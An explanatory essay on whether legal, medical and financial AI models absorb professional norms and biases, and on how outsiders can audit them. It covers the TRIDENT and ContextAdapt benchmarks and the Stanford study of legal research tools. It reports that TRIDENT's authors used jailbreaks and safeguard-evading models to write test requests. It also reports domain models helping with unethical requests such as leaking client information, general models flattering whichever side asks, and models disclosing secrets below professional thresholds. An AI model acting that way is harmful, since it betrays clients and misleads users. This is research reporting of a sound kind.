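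Court records can favour some parties for reasons that have little to do with who is right. The legal scholar Marc Galanter argued in *Why the "Haves" Come Out Ahead* (1974) that landlords, insurers, prosecutors and others who are often in court can plan for the long term, settling cases that might set a bad precedent for them and fighting those that might set a good one. A tenant with a single case usually just wants to keep the flat. Over time, published opinions would contain more rules that suit frequent litigants.

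Records of employment cases can be lopsided. Kevin Clermont and Stewart Schwab found that employees who sued for discrimination in federal court between 1979 and 2006 won about 15% of the time, while plaintiffs in other civil cases won about 51%. A model trained on these cases could reasonably predict that an employee will lose. That prediction may be accurate for cases that reach a judgment, but it is bad advice for someone with strong evidence, whose employer would probably offer to settle.

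How judges recount facts also depends on the type of case. When someone convicted of a crime argues on appeal that the evidence was too weak, American judges must view it in the light most favourable to the prosecution. When an employer asks a judge to reject a discrimination claim without a trial, the judge must view the evidence in the employee's favour. A developer who trained a model mostly on criminal appeals would therefore give it many accounts that follow the prosecution's version.

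A researcher could test whether a legal model has absorbed any of these biases by giving it and the base model it was built from the same disputes, and asking each to advise both sides. *TRIDENT* (Hui, Dong and colleagues, 2025) tested whether general and specialised models would refuse 887 requests that breach lawyers' professional rules, but not whose side their advice favours. The general models that Christian and Mazor tested mostly sided with whichever party was asking, which suggests flattery more than the influence of court records.

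A 2024 study in *Nature* by Valentin Hofmann and colleagues comes closer to testing for bias against defendants, though it used older general models, not legal ones. The models judged defendants from short texts in either African American English or standard American English. They convicted about 69% of the speakers of African American English and 62% of the others. When choosing between life imprisonment and death for murder, they sentenced about 28% of the speakers of African American English to death and 23% of the others. This is a bias against some defendants rather than a general bias towards prosecutors, and it could easily come from ordinary web text.

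### When following the profession is correct

A model that treats two patients differently is not always biased. A doctor should consider sickle cell disease sooner in a young Black patient with severe bone pain than in a White patient with the same pain, because the disease is much more common in Black patients. If a model did the same, a test that changes only the patient's race would count it as a difference. To call that difference a bias, the researcher needs a medical reason to think the two answers should be the same.

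Aljohani and colleagues counted changes in a model's answer as potential bias when the added phrase was about race, language, insurance or housing. They separately reported changes after phrases about an ambulance crew's advance warning or a recent hospital stay, because those changes may be medically justified. The fine-tuned model changed its answer after 10.5% of ambulance warnings, compared with 33.0% for the base model. Whether the lower rate is an improvement depends on how many of those changes a doctor would have made.

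A clause from a legal model that favours the landlord is a sign of bias only if the model also gives it to tenants or to people who haven't said which side they are on.

Professional practice can also be wrong for years before the profession corrects it. A formula that American laboratories widely used to estimate kidney function raised the result by about 16% for Black patients, which could delay a referral or a transplant. In 2021, a task force of kidney specialists recommended a formula without race. According to Young and Matthews, researchers later asked four commercial models nine questions about race-based medical misconceptions, and every model repeated some of them.

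Those were general models and were not compared with a base model, but some of the misconceptions came from medicine, so medical text is a likely source. A developer who trains a model on decades of medical journals would include many articles in the training data that use the old kidney formula and far fewer that correct it, unless they give recent guidance more weight.

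## Whether a profession's duties carry over to a model

A profession can punish members who break their duties, but it can't punish a model, which has no licence or money to lose. Asscher and Musolesi (2026), in *The relationship between professional and general ethics in generative AI*, argue that models still pick up some professional ethics in their early training, because professions work out their ethics largely in writing, by arguing over cases. They add that this ethics may be partial or inconsistent, and that only testing can show what a model has learned. A model might learn how lawyers talk about a duty without learning to act on it, or the reverse.

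### Four duties

Lawyers owe confidentiality to current and former clients, and doctors owe it to patients even after the patient dies. A professional who breaches it can face discipline or a lawsuit, and American courts generally can't force a lawyer to reveal what a client said in confidence. A model can recite the rule and decline to repeat a secret in a conversation, but confidentiality depends mostly on the company that runs the model, which decides how long to store conversations, who can read them and whether to train on them. In February 2026, a federal judge in New York held in *United States v. Heppner* that a defendant's exchanges with Claude were not privileged, partly because Claude is not a lawyer. *More lawyers tackle client AI use before beginning work* (Robert, 2026) reports that clients increasingly ask AI for legal guidance before they start working with a lawyer. Some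 of them may be writing down facts that the other side can later demand to see.

Loyalty means putting the client's interests first. A lawyer who acts for both landlord and tenant in one dispute risks discipline, and a judge can remove the lawyer from the case. Models can learn one part of loyalty, arguing for the client's side, because legal archives are full of such arguments. But loyalty also includes telling clients when their case is weak. The models in DLawBench tended to fall short of this duty by building on the client's story without checking it.

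A lawyer owes candour first to the court. Lawyers must not knowingly mislead a judge, and under the American Bar Association's (ABA) Model Rules they must cite a binding decision against their client if the other side has missed it. Doctors owe candour to the patient, including about their own errors. Judges enforce the lawyer's duty directly. In 2023, a New York judge fined two lawyers and their firm, but not OpenAI, $5,000 over a brief citing cases that ChatGPT had invented. The lawyer's duty of candour is probably the easiest duty for a model to copy, since a developer can check whether a draft cites the unfavourable decision. Old briefs are poor training data for this duty, though, because a brief that left out such a decision looks just like one written when no such decision existed.

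The duty of care requires professionals to use the skill of a reasonably competent colleague. Clients and patients enforce it mainly by suing for malpractice, with other professionals testifying about what a competent colleague would have done. A model can produce careful answers, and developers can use rubrics to reward a careful manner. But a doctor also chases a late test result, and a lawyer keeps track of the deadline for an appeal. However good its training, a chatbot that acts only when someone writes to it can't do either, and the developer would have to give it a calendar and permission to use the calendar.

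### TRIDENT: refusing to help break a duty

TRIDENT, first published by Hui and colleagues in July 2025, tests whether models refuse requests that would breach a professional code. It uses the ABA's Model Rules for law, the American Medical Association's nine principles for medicine and the CFA Institute's code for finance. Its list of legal rules leaves out Rule 3.3, which covers candour to a court.

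Hui and colleagues had models write the harmful requests, one principle at a time. Each request was a short message someone might plausibly send to a professional, such as a question about how to recommend a company without revealing a stake in it. The models' safety training made ordinary instructions fail more than 40% of the time, so the team used jailbreaks to get around it. GPT-4o wrote 750 candidates per field, and three models fine-tuned to evade safeguards wrote another 250.

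Three annotators then reviewed each request, and the team kept it only if all three agreed that it clearly violated a principle. This left 2,635 requests: 911 in finance, 887 in law and 837 in medicine. Three annotators also checked a model answer for each one. Hui and colleagues call the annotators domain experts, but the annotators needed only a bachelor's degree, relevant coursework and at least 90% on a 20-question ethics quiz, not a professional licence.

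The team put every request three times to each of 19 models:

| Group | Models |
|---|---|
| Closed general models | GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash |
| Open general models | Llama 3.1-8B, Llama 3.3-70B, Llama 4, Qwen3-235B, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-70B, Mixtral-8x7B |
| Legal models | AdaptLLM-Law-7B, DISC-LawLLM, Saul-7B-Instruct |
| Financial models | AdaptLLM-Finance-7B, FS-LLaMA, FinGPT |
| Medical models | MedAlpaca, Meditron-7B, Meditron-70B |
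| Safety models | Llama Guard 3-8B, Llama Guard 4-12B |

The domain models answered only the requests from their own field. Two judge models scored each answer from 1 (a clear refusal) to 5 (full compliance). When people rescored answers to 25 financial requests from five of the models, their scores differed from the judges' by 0.3 points or less on average.

GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash did best overall, while several domain models, particularly in law and finance, did worst. DISC-LawLLM, Saul-7B-Instruct and FS-LLaMA often complied when an unethical request resembled the ordinary questions of their field. When asked how to leak a client's information to the press without being caught, GPT-4o refused, but DISC-LawLLM suggested encrypted messaging apps or anonymous email. FS-LLaMA helped a user who wanted to show clients only the profitable years, while FinGPT, another financial model, refused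 the same request because it was misleading. Among the domain models, AdaptLLM-Finance-7B and MedAlpaca also did relatively well.

These results show that professional training does not guarantee ethical behaviour. Hui and colleagues also suggest that specialisation may sometimes raise failure rates, but the evidence is weaker because they did not compare the domain models with their base models. Saul-7B, for example, was built from Mistral 7B, which they did not test. Most of the domain models were also small, and Meditron's developers had warned against using it in medical practice without further alignment and testing. Kaplan's matched comparison provides better evidence, since fine-tuning on correct medical answers made models less likely to refuse harmful requests. The Llama Guard models scored well, but Meta built them to label text as safe or unsafe rather than to give advice.

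A model could get a perfect score on TRIDENT by refusing everything. To rule this out, Hui and colleagues gave the models 2,000 harmless questions per field. The general and domain models refused fewer than 1% of them, and the Llama Guard models at most 1.1%. But these questions came from existing tests of case law, financial calculation and medical knowledge, which give a model little reason to refuse. A harder check would use legitimate questions about the duties themselves, such as when a lawyer may reveal a client's plans.

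Whether some of TRIDENT's harmful requests are actually harmful is also debatable. One asks for a memo telling a legal team to be extra aggressive in cross-examination and to push the boundaries a bit. The approved answer stresses courtesy and warns against the tactic, but many trial lawyers would write the memo and explain where the boundaries are. The confidentiality questions test whether a model refuses to help someone else leak a secret, so a model could pass all of them and still repeat one client's information to another.

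### ContextAdapt: applying the right version of a duty

Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi (2026), in *CONTEXTADAPT*, tested whether models apply a duty differently when the profession's rules differ, and in the same way when they don't. They began with 45 codes and standards and kept 24: nine from medicine, five from law, seven from finance and three from national security. From these they extracted the default rule, the person or institution it protects and any exceptions, for each of three values: honesty, autonomy and confidentiality. The rules on confidentiality show how much one word can cover:

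| Field | What confidentiality protects | Main grounds for disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | The patient's information | Foreseeable serious harm, a legal requirement or the patient's consent |
| Law | The client's information, with no time limit | Reasonably certain death or serious injury, crime or fraud using the lawyer's services, the lawyer's own defence or the client's consent |
| Finance | The client's and the employer's information | Suspicious transactions, or serious wrongdoing after internal reporting has failed |
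| National security | Sources, methods and classified material | Authorised disclosure, or unlawful conduct reported internally first |

The main test had 107 scenarios, of which 80 covered default rules, 24 covered exceptions and three covered contested points that the team did not score. In one exception, a solicitor has a filing due today, the client is unconscious in hospital and the right step is obvious, so the solicitor should file. In a matching scenario, the client has missed two calls but nothing is urgent, so the solicitor should wait.

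Twelve general models answered each scenario ten times, under instructions that they were the professional and must decide. Three judge models gave each answer 1 if the action matched the codes, 0.5 if it partly matched and 0 if it didn't.

The average score was 95.9%. Across fields and values, scores ranged from 90.6% for medical confidentiality to 99.4% for honesty in finance. In 3.5% of the relevant answers, models missed an exception that applied, and in 1.3% they invoked one that didn't.

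The models gave professional reasons much less often than they chose the right action. Of the classified answers, 46.1% relied on the relevant profession's rules, while 42.1% relied on a general principle such as honesty. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite gave professional reasons most often, in 76.9% of its answers, and Gemma 2 27B least often, in 25.6%. The models often acted correctly without citing the profession's rules, whereas one might expect a model that learned about duties from text to know the rules but fail to follow them. General alignment training may partly explain this, since it also teaches honesty and discretion.

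A second experiment used 144 scenarios to test whether irrelevant details changed the models' answers. Naming the profession made almost no difference, nor did asking the model to advise rather than decide. But models scored 93.7% when the consequences were serious and 83.4% when they were minor, although the same professional rule applied in both cases.

In the medical honesty scenarios, Llama 3.1 70B scored 100% at high stakes and 8.8% at low stakes, although doctors owe patients the truth about minor matters too. In the medical confidentiality scenarios, Gemma 3 27B scored 92.5% at low stakes and 30.0% at higher stakes, even though the danger never reached the level that permits disclosure. In both cases, models disclosed more as the consequences became more serious, which is reasonable but does not follow the professional rule.

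No practising professional checked Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi's scenarios or their summary of the codes, and most of the codes come from Britain, the United States or international bodies. The three judge models were among the 12 models tested, though they were not told which model had written each answer. Command A found professional reasons in 28.9% of answers and GPT-5.6 Luna in 50.6%, though all three judges ranked the models similarly. The study tested only what models say they would do in invented cases. It included no domain models, so the results can't show whether training on a professional corpus would help.

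### When duties conflict

Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi examined one value at a time, but the hardest professional decisions involve several. Legal ethics permits lawyers to favour their clients to some extent, and medical ethics can put a patient's benefit ahead of other people's, as Asscher and Musolesi point out. General statements of AI ethics tend to favour fairness to everyone, so they can conflict with a lawyer's duty to take the client's side.

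The legal rules limit partisanship. A landlord's lawyer may argue that the full rent is due but must not lie about the facts. If the tenant has no lawyer, the landlord's lawyer must not pose as neutral or give the tenant any legal advice except to find a lawyer. A model could follow those rules if it could identify whom it was helping and whom it was writing to. But the usual defence of partisanship assumes that both sides have an advocate, so it is weaker when the tenant has none.

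Confidentiality can conflict with a duty to warn others. *Client insists on lying in loan application?* (Hudson, 2026) reports on a new ABA ethics opinion about lawyers who know that a client is about to commit a crime or fraud. It recommends a "noisy withdrawal" in the situation its title describes. The lawyer stops representing the client and openly disowns earlier work, which alerts others that something is wrong without revealing what the client said.

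A chatbot can refuse to continue, but the client can open another chat, and the lender learns nothing. Usually only the provider can warn anyone. OpenAI said in 2025 that it may refer a conversation to the police if its human reviewers find an imminent threat of serious physical harm to others. This policy is close to the lawyers' exception for death or serious injury, but a company wrote it and can change it without asking any profession. In the medical results in ContextAdapt, several models disclosed secrets before the professional threshold was met, which is a reason not to leave the decision to the model.

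The vendor's commercial interest can also conflict with the user's. According to *AI Agents and the Law* (2025), part of an agent's loyalty is giving all the benefits of its actions to the principal, the person it acts for. It criticises an example in OpenAI's published rules for its models, in which a model declines to give information about a competitor's product. A publisher's AI legal assistant could fail its users in the same way by not mentioning that a rival's guide covers their problem better.

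Lange (2026), in *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation*, argues that such a conflict of interest is wrong even if no user suffers. A trustee who invests the trust's money in a venture she profits from has broken her duty even if the venture succeeds. Lange also thinks the conflict is harder to remove from AI than from financial advice. An adviser's commission is separate from the advice, but a developer may train a model directly on whether users keep returning. For a professional product, the signal might be renewed subscriptions, and law firms renew far more of those than tenants facing eviction do.

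### One assistant for the lawyer, the tenant and the judge

Suppose three people use the same legal assistant in the dispute over the broken air conditioning. The landlord's lawyer wants arguments for full rent, the tenant has no lawyer and wants to know how much to pay, and the judge wants to know the law. When the lawyer uses the assistant, it should serve the landlord's interests, much as a paralegal would. The tenant will naturally assume that it is working for the tenant, though no professional is responsible for its answer. The judge needs an assistant that favours neither party.

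A human adviser could not work for all three. Lawyers' conflicts generally extend to everyone in their firm, so a colleague could not take the tenant's case either. This rule exists mainly because colleagues may share secrets and have a common financial interest. A model that keeps nothing between conversations doesn't pass on secrets, although the vendor may hold all three records. The financial interest remains if the vendor earns much more from landlords' lawyers than from tenants.

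The conflict rules were also not designed for a model shared by both sides and the judge. Courts rely on each side to find the other's mistakes. If the assistant's answers present full rent as normal, the lawyer will argue for it, the tenant may accept it and the judge may recognise it as the standard position. They would seem to have reached this view independently, even though they all got it from the same model.

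Separate instructions for each role could reduce this problem. The version for judges could set out the best argument for each side, and the version for the public could begin by asking who the user is. The vendor would still need to check that the model followed them, because a preference from training could persist in all three versions.

### Making the supervising professional responsible

American bar associations have mostly left professional duties with lawyers. In Formal Opinion 512, issued in July 2024, the American Bar Association applied its existing rules to lawyers' use of generative AI. Lawyers must understand the tools they use and check the results as closely as the task requires. They also need a client's informed consent before putting confidential information into a tool that learns from what users enter.

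The Alabama State Bar's *Artificial intelligence use best practices under existing professional conduct rules* likewise says that AI creates no new ethical duties and that lawyers remain fully responsible for their work. National Law Review's *Alabama State Bar Issues AI Ethics Guidance for Lawyers* (2026) reports that the opinion also covers agentic tools, which carry out several steps on their own. California updated its guidance for such tools in May 2026, according to Internet For Lawyers, a site that tracks ethics opinions. The New York State Bar Association's *Legal Ethics Guidelines for Lawyers’ Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), approved on 31 October, include separate guidelines on verifying AI-assisted work and on bias.

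A committee of the New York City Bar Association has called for a national AI framework within the Model Rules, according to Law360's *NYC Bar Committee Calls For Nationwide AI Rules Framework*. The committee concluded that AI tools "cannot substitute for professional legal judgment".

The practical case for this approach is that a lawyer has a licence and usually insurance, and a client who suffers from bad work knows whom to sue. Lawyers who expect to answer for a brief also have a good reason to read it before filing it.

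However, supervision works only for faults that the supervisor can see. A lawyer can look up a citation and find that the case doesn't exist, but can't find out whether the developer included landlords' leases four times in the training data. A clause skewed by that choice will pass a legal check because it is valid. Agentic tools make supervision harder, because a lawyer who checks every step loses most of the time saved. *Who supervises the system?* (Meyers and Adler, 2026), a column by two executives of the law firm Akerman, discusses lawyers' oversight of such tools.

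For people without a lawyer, no one supervises the AI. A rule that makes lawyers responsible for AI does not protect the tenant in the air-conditioning dispute unless the landlord's lawyer breaks it.

### Placing duties on the model or its provider

Other proposals would build duties into the AI system. *AI Agents and the Law* recommends training agents to be loyal to the principal except where that would break the law. *Who Does Your AI Work For?* (2026) proposes designing conversational agents as digital fiduciaries. A fiduciary must put another person's interests first because that person depends on the fiduciary's judgement.

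Training can make a model behave more loyally, but it can't give the tenant anyone to sue. Lange therefore places the duties on the developer, or on whichever company controls the relevant decisions. That company sets the model's training, memory and updates, none of which users can inspect. Lange argues that a company takes on a fiduciary's role when it designs a system that appears to act for the user and invites reliance, even if the company denies that role in its contract.

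Lange translates the duties into rules for how the company works. Loyalty would require it to separate the staff responsible for user engagement from those who decide how the model treats users, and to have outsiders review its training. Care would require it to look for harms that no single user could notice. Candour would require it to give advance notice of important changes. For a licensed product, that could include telling doctors that a contract has expired and a group of journals is no longer in the library.

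Lange's theory applies to long-term use and is weakest for tools that people use only once. A law firm that uses an assistant every day would probably qualify for protection. A tenant who asks one question the night before a hearing might not, although the tenant has no other adviser. Lange also leaves open what happens when someone runs an open-weight model on their own computer.

In 2019, the legal scholars Lina Khan and David Pozen raised broader objections to proposed fiduciary duties for online platforms. As Lange summarises them, the conflict of interest is built into the companies' business, courts would struggle to enforce the duties for so many users, and the fiduciary label could discourage stronger regulation. Lange responds by covering fewer products and treating the duties as an addition to regulation. That seems reasonable, but it doesn't remove the incentive to keep users subscribing.

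Professional products also often have users who are opponents, such as a landlord and a tenant in the same dispute. A vendor can't put both users' interests first, and Lange leaves conflicts between users to later work. A law firm would turn one of them away. A vendor that did the same would have to exclude either landlords or tenants as a group, and would probably choose to serve landlords.

A narrower duty would avoid this problem. The vendor could not put its own interests ahead of a user's, and it would have to look for slants in its model and disclose them, but it would not have to take anyone's side. The lawyer would still be responsible for checking the citations and choosing the clause, and the vendor for what only it can check, such as how many of its lease templates were written for landlords.

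## How outsiders can audit a closed domain model

An audit is a structured test of a model by someone other than its owner, and the auditor's access limits what it can establish. A vendor can count how many of its lease templates favour landlords, but most outsiders can only buy a subscription and ask the model questions. A tenants' group with one subscription could show that a legal assistant leaves out tenants' rights, but not that the publisher's leases were the cause.

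### What each level of access allows

Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, describe several levels of access. With black-box access, an auditor can only send a system questions and read its answers. Grey-box access adds some internal information, such as the probability of each word. White-box access covers the whole model, including its weights (the numerical parameters), and allows the auditor to train it further. Outside-the-box access covers the material around the model, such as training data and the developer's own test results. For a domain model, each level supports different claims about norms:

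| Access | What the auditor can do | Claims it can support |
|---|---|---|
| Product account | Type in questions and compare the answers | The product treats some users or parties differently |
| Programming interface | Send thousands of questions automatically, and perhaps turn off retrieval or see word probabilities | How often this happens, and whether the library or the added training contributes |
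| Weights | Examine and change the model's internal activity, or train it further | What inside the model the behaviour depends on, and whether later training has hidden a habit |
| Training data, rubrics and saved versions | Count documents, read grading criteria and test the model from each stage | Which documents or criteria probably caused it |

An auditor can save a lot of work if the interface shows word probabilities. For example, it might show that "rent shall not abate" has a probability of 55% at a certain point in a lease, a figure the auditor would otherwise need hundreds of answers to estimate. The auditor still needs to test many different leases, because the probability might be 5% in the next one.

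Chen and colleagues compared Thomson with its base model, Qwen3.5-397B, on identical prompts, and allowed search tools only in tests that provided them to every model. Thomson averaged 78.4 on the legal tests and Qwen averaged 73.3. An outsider could run the same comparison on the air-conditioning clause. Anyone can download Qwen, but the outsider would need a way to question Thomson without its library and product instructions. To isolate the effect of the leases, they would also need versions of Thomson saved between the training stages.

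An auditor with access to the model's weights could look for internal activity that tracks whether the user is a landlord or a tenant, weaken it, and see whether the clause the model drafts changes. If the training data were also available, the auditor might find that pro-landlord leases were included four times and other leases once. That would be a likely cause of a pro-landlord slant, and the auditor could test it by training two small models, one on that mixture and one on a mixture that includes every lease once.

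### A paired-prompt audit, step by step

In a paired-prompt audit, the auditor asks the same question twice and changes one detail. Suppose a tenants' group suspects that a legal assistant tells tenants less about their rights than it tells tenants' lawyers. The group could proceed as follows (the results below are invented):

1. It writes down its hypothesis and publishes it before the test. Answers to tenants without a lawyer will omit a rent reduction that the lease provides more often than answers to tenants' lawyers.
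2. It collects 700 different disputes in which the lease provides a reduction. A landlords' lawyer and a tenants' lawyer both confirm that a competent answer would mention it.
3. It writes two versions of each question. One includes "I'm the tenant and I don't have a lawyer", and the other "I'm the tenant's lawyer". A third version changes only the lawyer's first name, to measure random variation.
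4. It asks the questions in random order, each in a new conversation, and records the dates.
5. Two people grade each answer without knowing which version produced it.
6. It compares the two answers in each pair.

The number of disputes comes from a standard formula for the prompts needed in each group:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two rates of the unwanted answer. The 1.96 sets the risk of a false alarm at 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference (80% power). To detect a rise from 10% to 15%, the group needs about 680 independent prompts per version. Detecting a rise from 10% to 20% would take only about 200.

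Pairing can reduce these numbers because the two versions of a dispute often get the same grade. If 7% of pairs changed for the worse and 2% for the better, about 280 pairs would be enough. Auditors rarely know those percentages in advance, so planning for 700 is sensible.

Suppose the grades come out like this:

| | Lawyer's answer omits the reduction | Lawyer's answer mentions it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
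| Tenant's answer omits the reduction | 42 | 63 | 105 |
| Tenant's answer mentions it | 28 | 567 | 595 |
| Total | 70 | 630 | 700 |

The tenant's answers omitted the reduction 15% of the time and the lawyer's 10%. In 91 pairs, only one of the two answers omitted it, and in 63 of those it was the tenant's. If the sentence about the user made no difference, a split that uneven would occur less than once in 2,000 audits. The 95% confidence interval for the 5-point difference runs from 2.4 to 7.6 percentage points.

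The third version helps rule out random variation. If changing the lawyer's name made 31 answers worse and 29 better, the assistant's answers vary a good deal between attempts, but not in one direction.

The group could then report that this product, on those dates, omitted the reduction more often when the user was a tenant without a lawyer, but the group couldn't say why. The assistant might write shorter answers for laypeople, which the group could check by comparing answers of similar length.

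#### Repeats, variants and grading errors

The figure of 680 assumes that each answer is independent of the others. Answers to the same question tend to be alike, so the auditor has to multiply the number of answers by the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

In this formula, m is the number of answers per question, and ρ measures how alike those answers are, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). If the auditor asks each question five times and ρ is 0.5, the design effect is 3. Each group then needs about 2,040 answers, from about 410 different questions. Asking each question more times reduces the number of different questions needed, but at this value of ρ, never below 340.

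Variants of one scenario cause the same problem. Suppose the 700 disputes were 70 leases with ten small variations each, and ρ was 0.2. The design effect would be 2.8, and the auditor would need about 1,900 prompts per group. In the invented result, the confidence interval would widen to between 0.6 and 9.4 points. An auditor who treated the 700 disputes as independent would be far too sure of the size of the effect.

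Grading mistakes also raise the number of prompts an auditor needs. The judge model in Kaplan's experiment on medical advice missed 23% of known harmful answers. With a grader like that, true rates of 10% and 15% would look like 7.7% and 11.6%, and the auditor would need about 920 prompts per group.

### Reversing the roles

An auditor can measure flattery and bias towards one party separately by using role reversal, which means presenting the same dispute from each side. Suppose an assistant puts the landlord's chance of winning at 80% when the landlord asks and at 50% when the tenant asks. The average, 65%, is its estimate with the flattery cancelled out, and each answer is shifted 15 points from that average towards whoever is asking. If a panel of experts puts the chance at 50%, the assistant is also biased by 15 points towards landlords.

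This calculation assumes that the assistant flatters both sides equally. The auditor can check this by asking a third time as a judge, which should produce an answer near 65% if the assumption holds. The calculation also assumes that the panel is right, so the choice of experts matters as much here as it does in training.

The method works for advice about who is likely to win, but it doesn't work in the same way for drafting, because a landlord's lawyer and a tenant's lawyer should get different clauses. For drafting, the auditor could check whether the assistant writes equally strong clauses for both sides and asks who the client is when the user hasn't said.

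A panel for the air-conditioning dispute could split the grading between tenants and lawyers from both sides, just as a training rubric could. To test whether they understood the answer, the tenants would also say what they would do next, such as pay in full, pay less or look for help. The auditor should publish each group's grades separately, since an average would hide a disagreement between the two sides' lawyers.

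### Was a particular text in the training data?

An auditor may also want to know whether a model was trained on a particular document, such as a publisher's pro-landlord lease. Membership inference tests look for signs of this. The simplest ones measure how well the model predicts each word of the document, since models tend to be better at predicting text they were trained on.

These tests are unreliable for large language models. In 2024, Michael Duan and colleagues tried several on models with known training data and found that most did little better than guessing. Some earlier results had looked better because the texts in the training data were older than the comparison texts. Also in 2024, Debeshee Das and colleagues showed that simple methods could beat published tests without using the model, by picking up clues such as dates.

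Professional text makes the problem worse because so much of it repeats. A model may predict a lease clause well because it has read many similar leases, or a headnote because it has read the opinion. For a fair comparison, the auditor needs headnotes that the model definitely hasn't seen, written by the same editors in the same months as the ones being tested, and usually only the publisher has those.

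Word-for-word reproduction is better evidence. If a model with retrieval turned off is given the first sentence of a long practice note and reproduces the rest exactly, it almost certainly trained on a copy, though possibly one that someone had posted elsewhere. Failure to reproduce the note doesn't show that the model wasn't trained on it, because models memorise only a small part of their training data.

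A data owner can prepare for a test by hiding a unique invented sentence in its documents. If a model later assigns that sentence a much higher probability than similar invented sentences that the owner kept private, the model has probably trained on the documents. This method doesn't work for models that already exist, and a developer's filters may remove the sentence before training.

### The Stanford test of legal research tools

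In spring 2024, Magesh, Surani and colleagues, a team based mainly at Stanford University, used ordinary accounts to audit three closed legal products (*Hallucination-Free?*, 2025). They wrote or collected 202 questions: 80 general research questions, 70 that depended on a place or time, 22 that rested on a false premise and 30 that asked for simple facts. They registered the questions publicly before the test, pasted each one into the products and graded the answers by hand. A grader who had not seen the first grades rescored 48 answers and gave the same grade to 85.4% of them.

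The team counted an answer as a hallucination if it said something false or wrongly claimed that a source supported it. Refusals, and correct statements without a citation, counted as incomplete:

| Product | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 20% | 62% | 17% |

All three hallucinated less than GPT-4 did without a search tool. Westlaw's answers were the longest, averaging 350 words compared with 219 for Lexis+ AI, which gave them more chances to contain an error.

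Many errors involved legal conventions rather than invented cases. Westlaw's tool generated a claim that the Nebraska Supreme Court had reversed the US Supreme Court on a point of federal law, which a state court cannot do. It also mislabelled a litigant's argument as the court's decision. Lexis+ AI labelled a rule as good law and cited the case that had overruled it.

The products listed the documents they had retrieved, so the team could suggest causes of hallucinations without seeing inside the models. Reasoning errors contributed to 61% of Westlaw's hallucinated answers. For Lexis+ AI, the most common cause was poor retrieval, at 47%. The audit did not test whose side the answers favoured.

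#### The dispute over access

Thomson Reuters refused the research team access to Westlaw's main AI tool three times, so the first version of the study tested Ask Practical Law AI instead, which searches only Practical Law's guidance. LawNext's *Stanford Will Augment Its Study Finding That AI Legal Research Tools Hallucinate* (2024) criticised the study for quoting an executive's claim that retrieval cuts hallucinations "to nearly zero", because he had made it about the Westlaw tool. In Law360's *Nearly 1 In 5 Queries Cause Legal AI Tools To Hallucinate*, a Thomson Reuters spokesperson said that researching court decisions and statutes was not the "intended use" of Ask Practical Law AI. Both objections were fair, but the team didn't have the right product because the company had refused access to it.

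Thomson Reuters granted access after the first results came out, and the team ran its questions through Westlaw's tool in late May 2024. The tool hallucinated about twice as often as the other two.

Thomson Reuters replied that its own tests showed about 90% accuracy. In those tests, two lawyers graded each answer to hundreds of real research questions, and a more senior lawyer settled disagreements. The company suggested that the Stanford questions included types its customers rarely ask, and proposed a consortium to develop shared tests.

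Magesh and colleagues deliberately made their questions hard and did not present their results as error rates for everyday use. But hallucination rates were also high on general research questions, so the choice of questions probably doesn't explain the whole gap between 42% and 90%. The team published a random half of its questions, answers and grades and withheld the rest for future tests. The company's reply included no questions or answers that an outsider could check.

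The parties also disagreed about what to count. LexisNexis' *Stanford Study Finds Lexis+ AI Provides Accurate Responses* explains that the company promised "hallucination-free" linked citations, not perfect answers. A link can lead to a real case that doesn't support the claim, so a product could meet that promise and still fail many of the Stanford questions. In *How Harmful Are Errors in AI Research Results?*, written for Thomson Reuters, Dahn (2024) preferred the word "errors" and complained that critics had not discussed how much harm errors do. Auditors could answer that reasonable question by observing whether lawyers catch the errors.

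These error rates are now out of date. LLRX's *“Hallucinations” by West & Lexis AI?* (2026) advises caution because the study appears to cover older versions of the products. The method still works, and anyone with accounts and enough lawyers could repeat it.

### Newer tests, and who takes part

In *Benchmarking Legal RAG*, Afane, Hariri and colleagues (2026) tested tools from Westlaw and LexisNexis that compare the laws of all 50 states. They asked 1,647 yes-or-no questions about unemployment insurance and used a survey by lawyers at the US Department of Labor as the answer key. Westlaw's tool was right 58% of the time and Lexis+ AI 64%.

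Westlaw's tool found 91% of the provisions in the answer key, but half of its "yes" answers were wrong. Lexis+ AI missed 71% of the provisions, so someone relying on it would often wrongly conclude that a state had no such rule. Westlaw's tool accepted only 300 characters per question, so the team had to cut most of the background it gave the other tools.

A research tool called STARA scored 83%. When the researchers rechecked its apparent errors, many turned out to be gaps in the government survey used as the answer key. For example, the survey had missed self-employment programmes or laws authorising them in five states. Correcting for such gaps raised STARA's score to 92%. The researchers, some of whom had helped develop STARA, did not recheck the commercial tools in the same way, so those tools' scores may be too low. The gaps also show that an answer key written by experienced lawyers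 can contain the profession's own omissions.

Some testers, such as Vals AI, a company that evaluates AI products, let vendors decide whether to take part. Its *VLAIR* report (2025) compared three legal products and ChatGPT with lawyers on 200 research questions. The AI products scored between 74% and 78% overall, and the lawyers scored 69%. ChatGPT and the legal products were equally accurate, at 80%, but the legal products cited better sources.

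Vals AI tests a product only with the vendor's consent and lets the vendor withdraw before publication. *Vals AI's Latest Benchmark Finds Legal and General AI Now Outperform Lawyers* (LawNext, 2025) reports that Thomson Reuters and LexisNexis did not take part in the benchmark and that vLex, another large legal research company, withdrew. LexisNexis had also withdrawn from an earlier Vals study, telling Artificial Lawyer that a product upgrade had made the results out of date (*Vals Publishes Results of First Legal AI Benchmark Study*, 2025). A vendor that expects a bad score has a strong reason to withdraw, so the published scores probably make legal products in general look better than they are.

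General models are much easier to test without permission because outsiders can use their developers' interfaces. Vals AI's *LegalBench* leaderboard covered 149 models on 1 October 2026, with Claude Fable 5 first at 88.56%. The leaderboard tests models rather than research products, so it can't measure how well a publisher's assistant uses the publisher's library.

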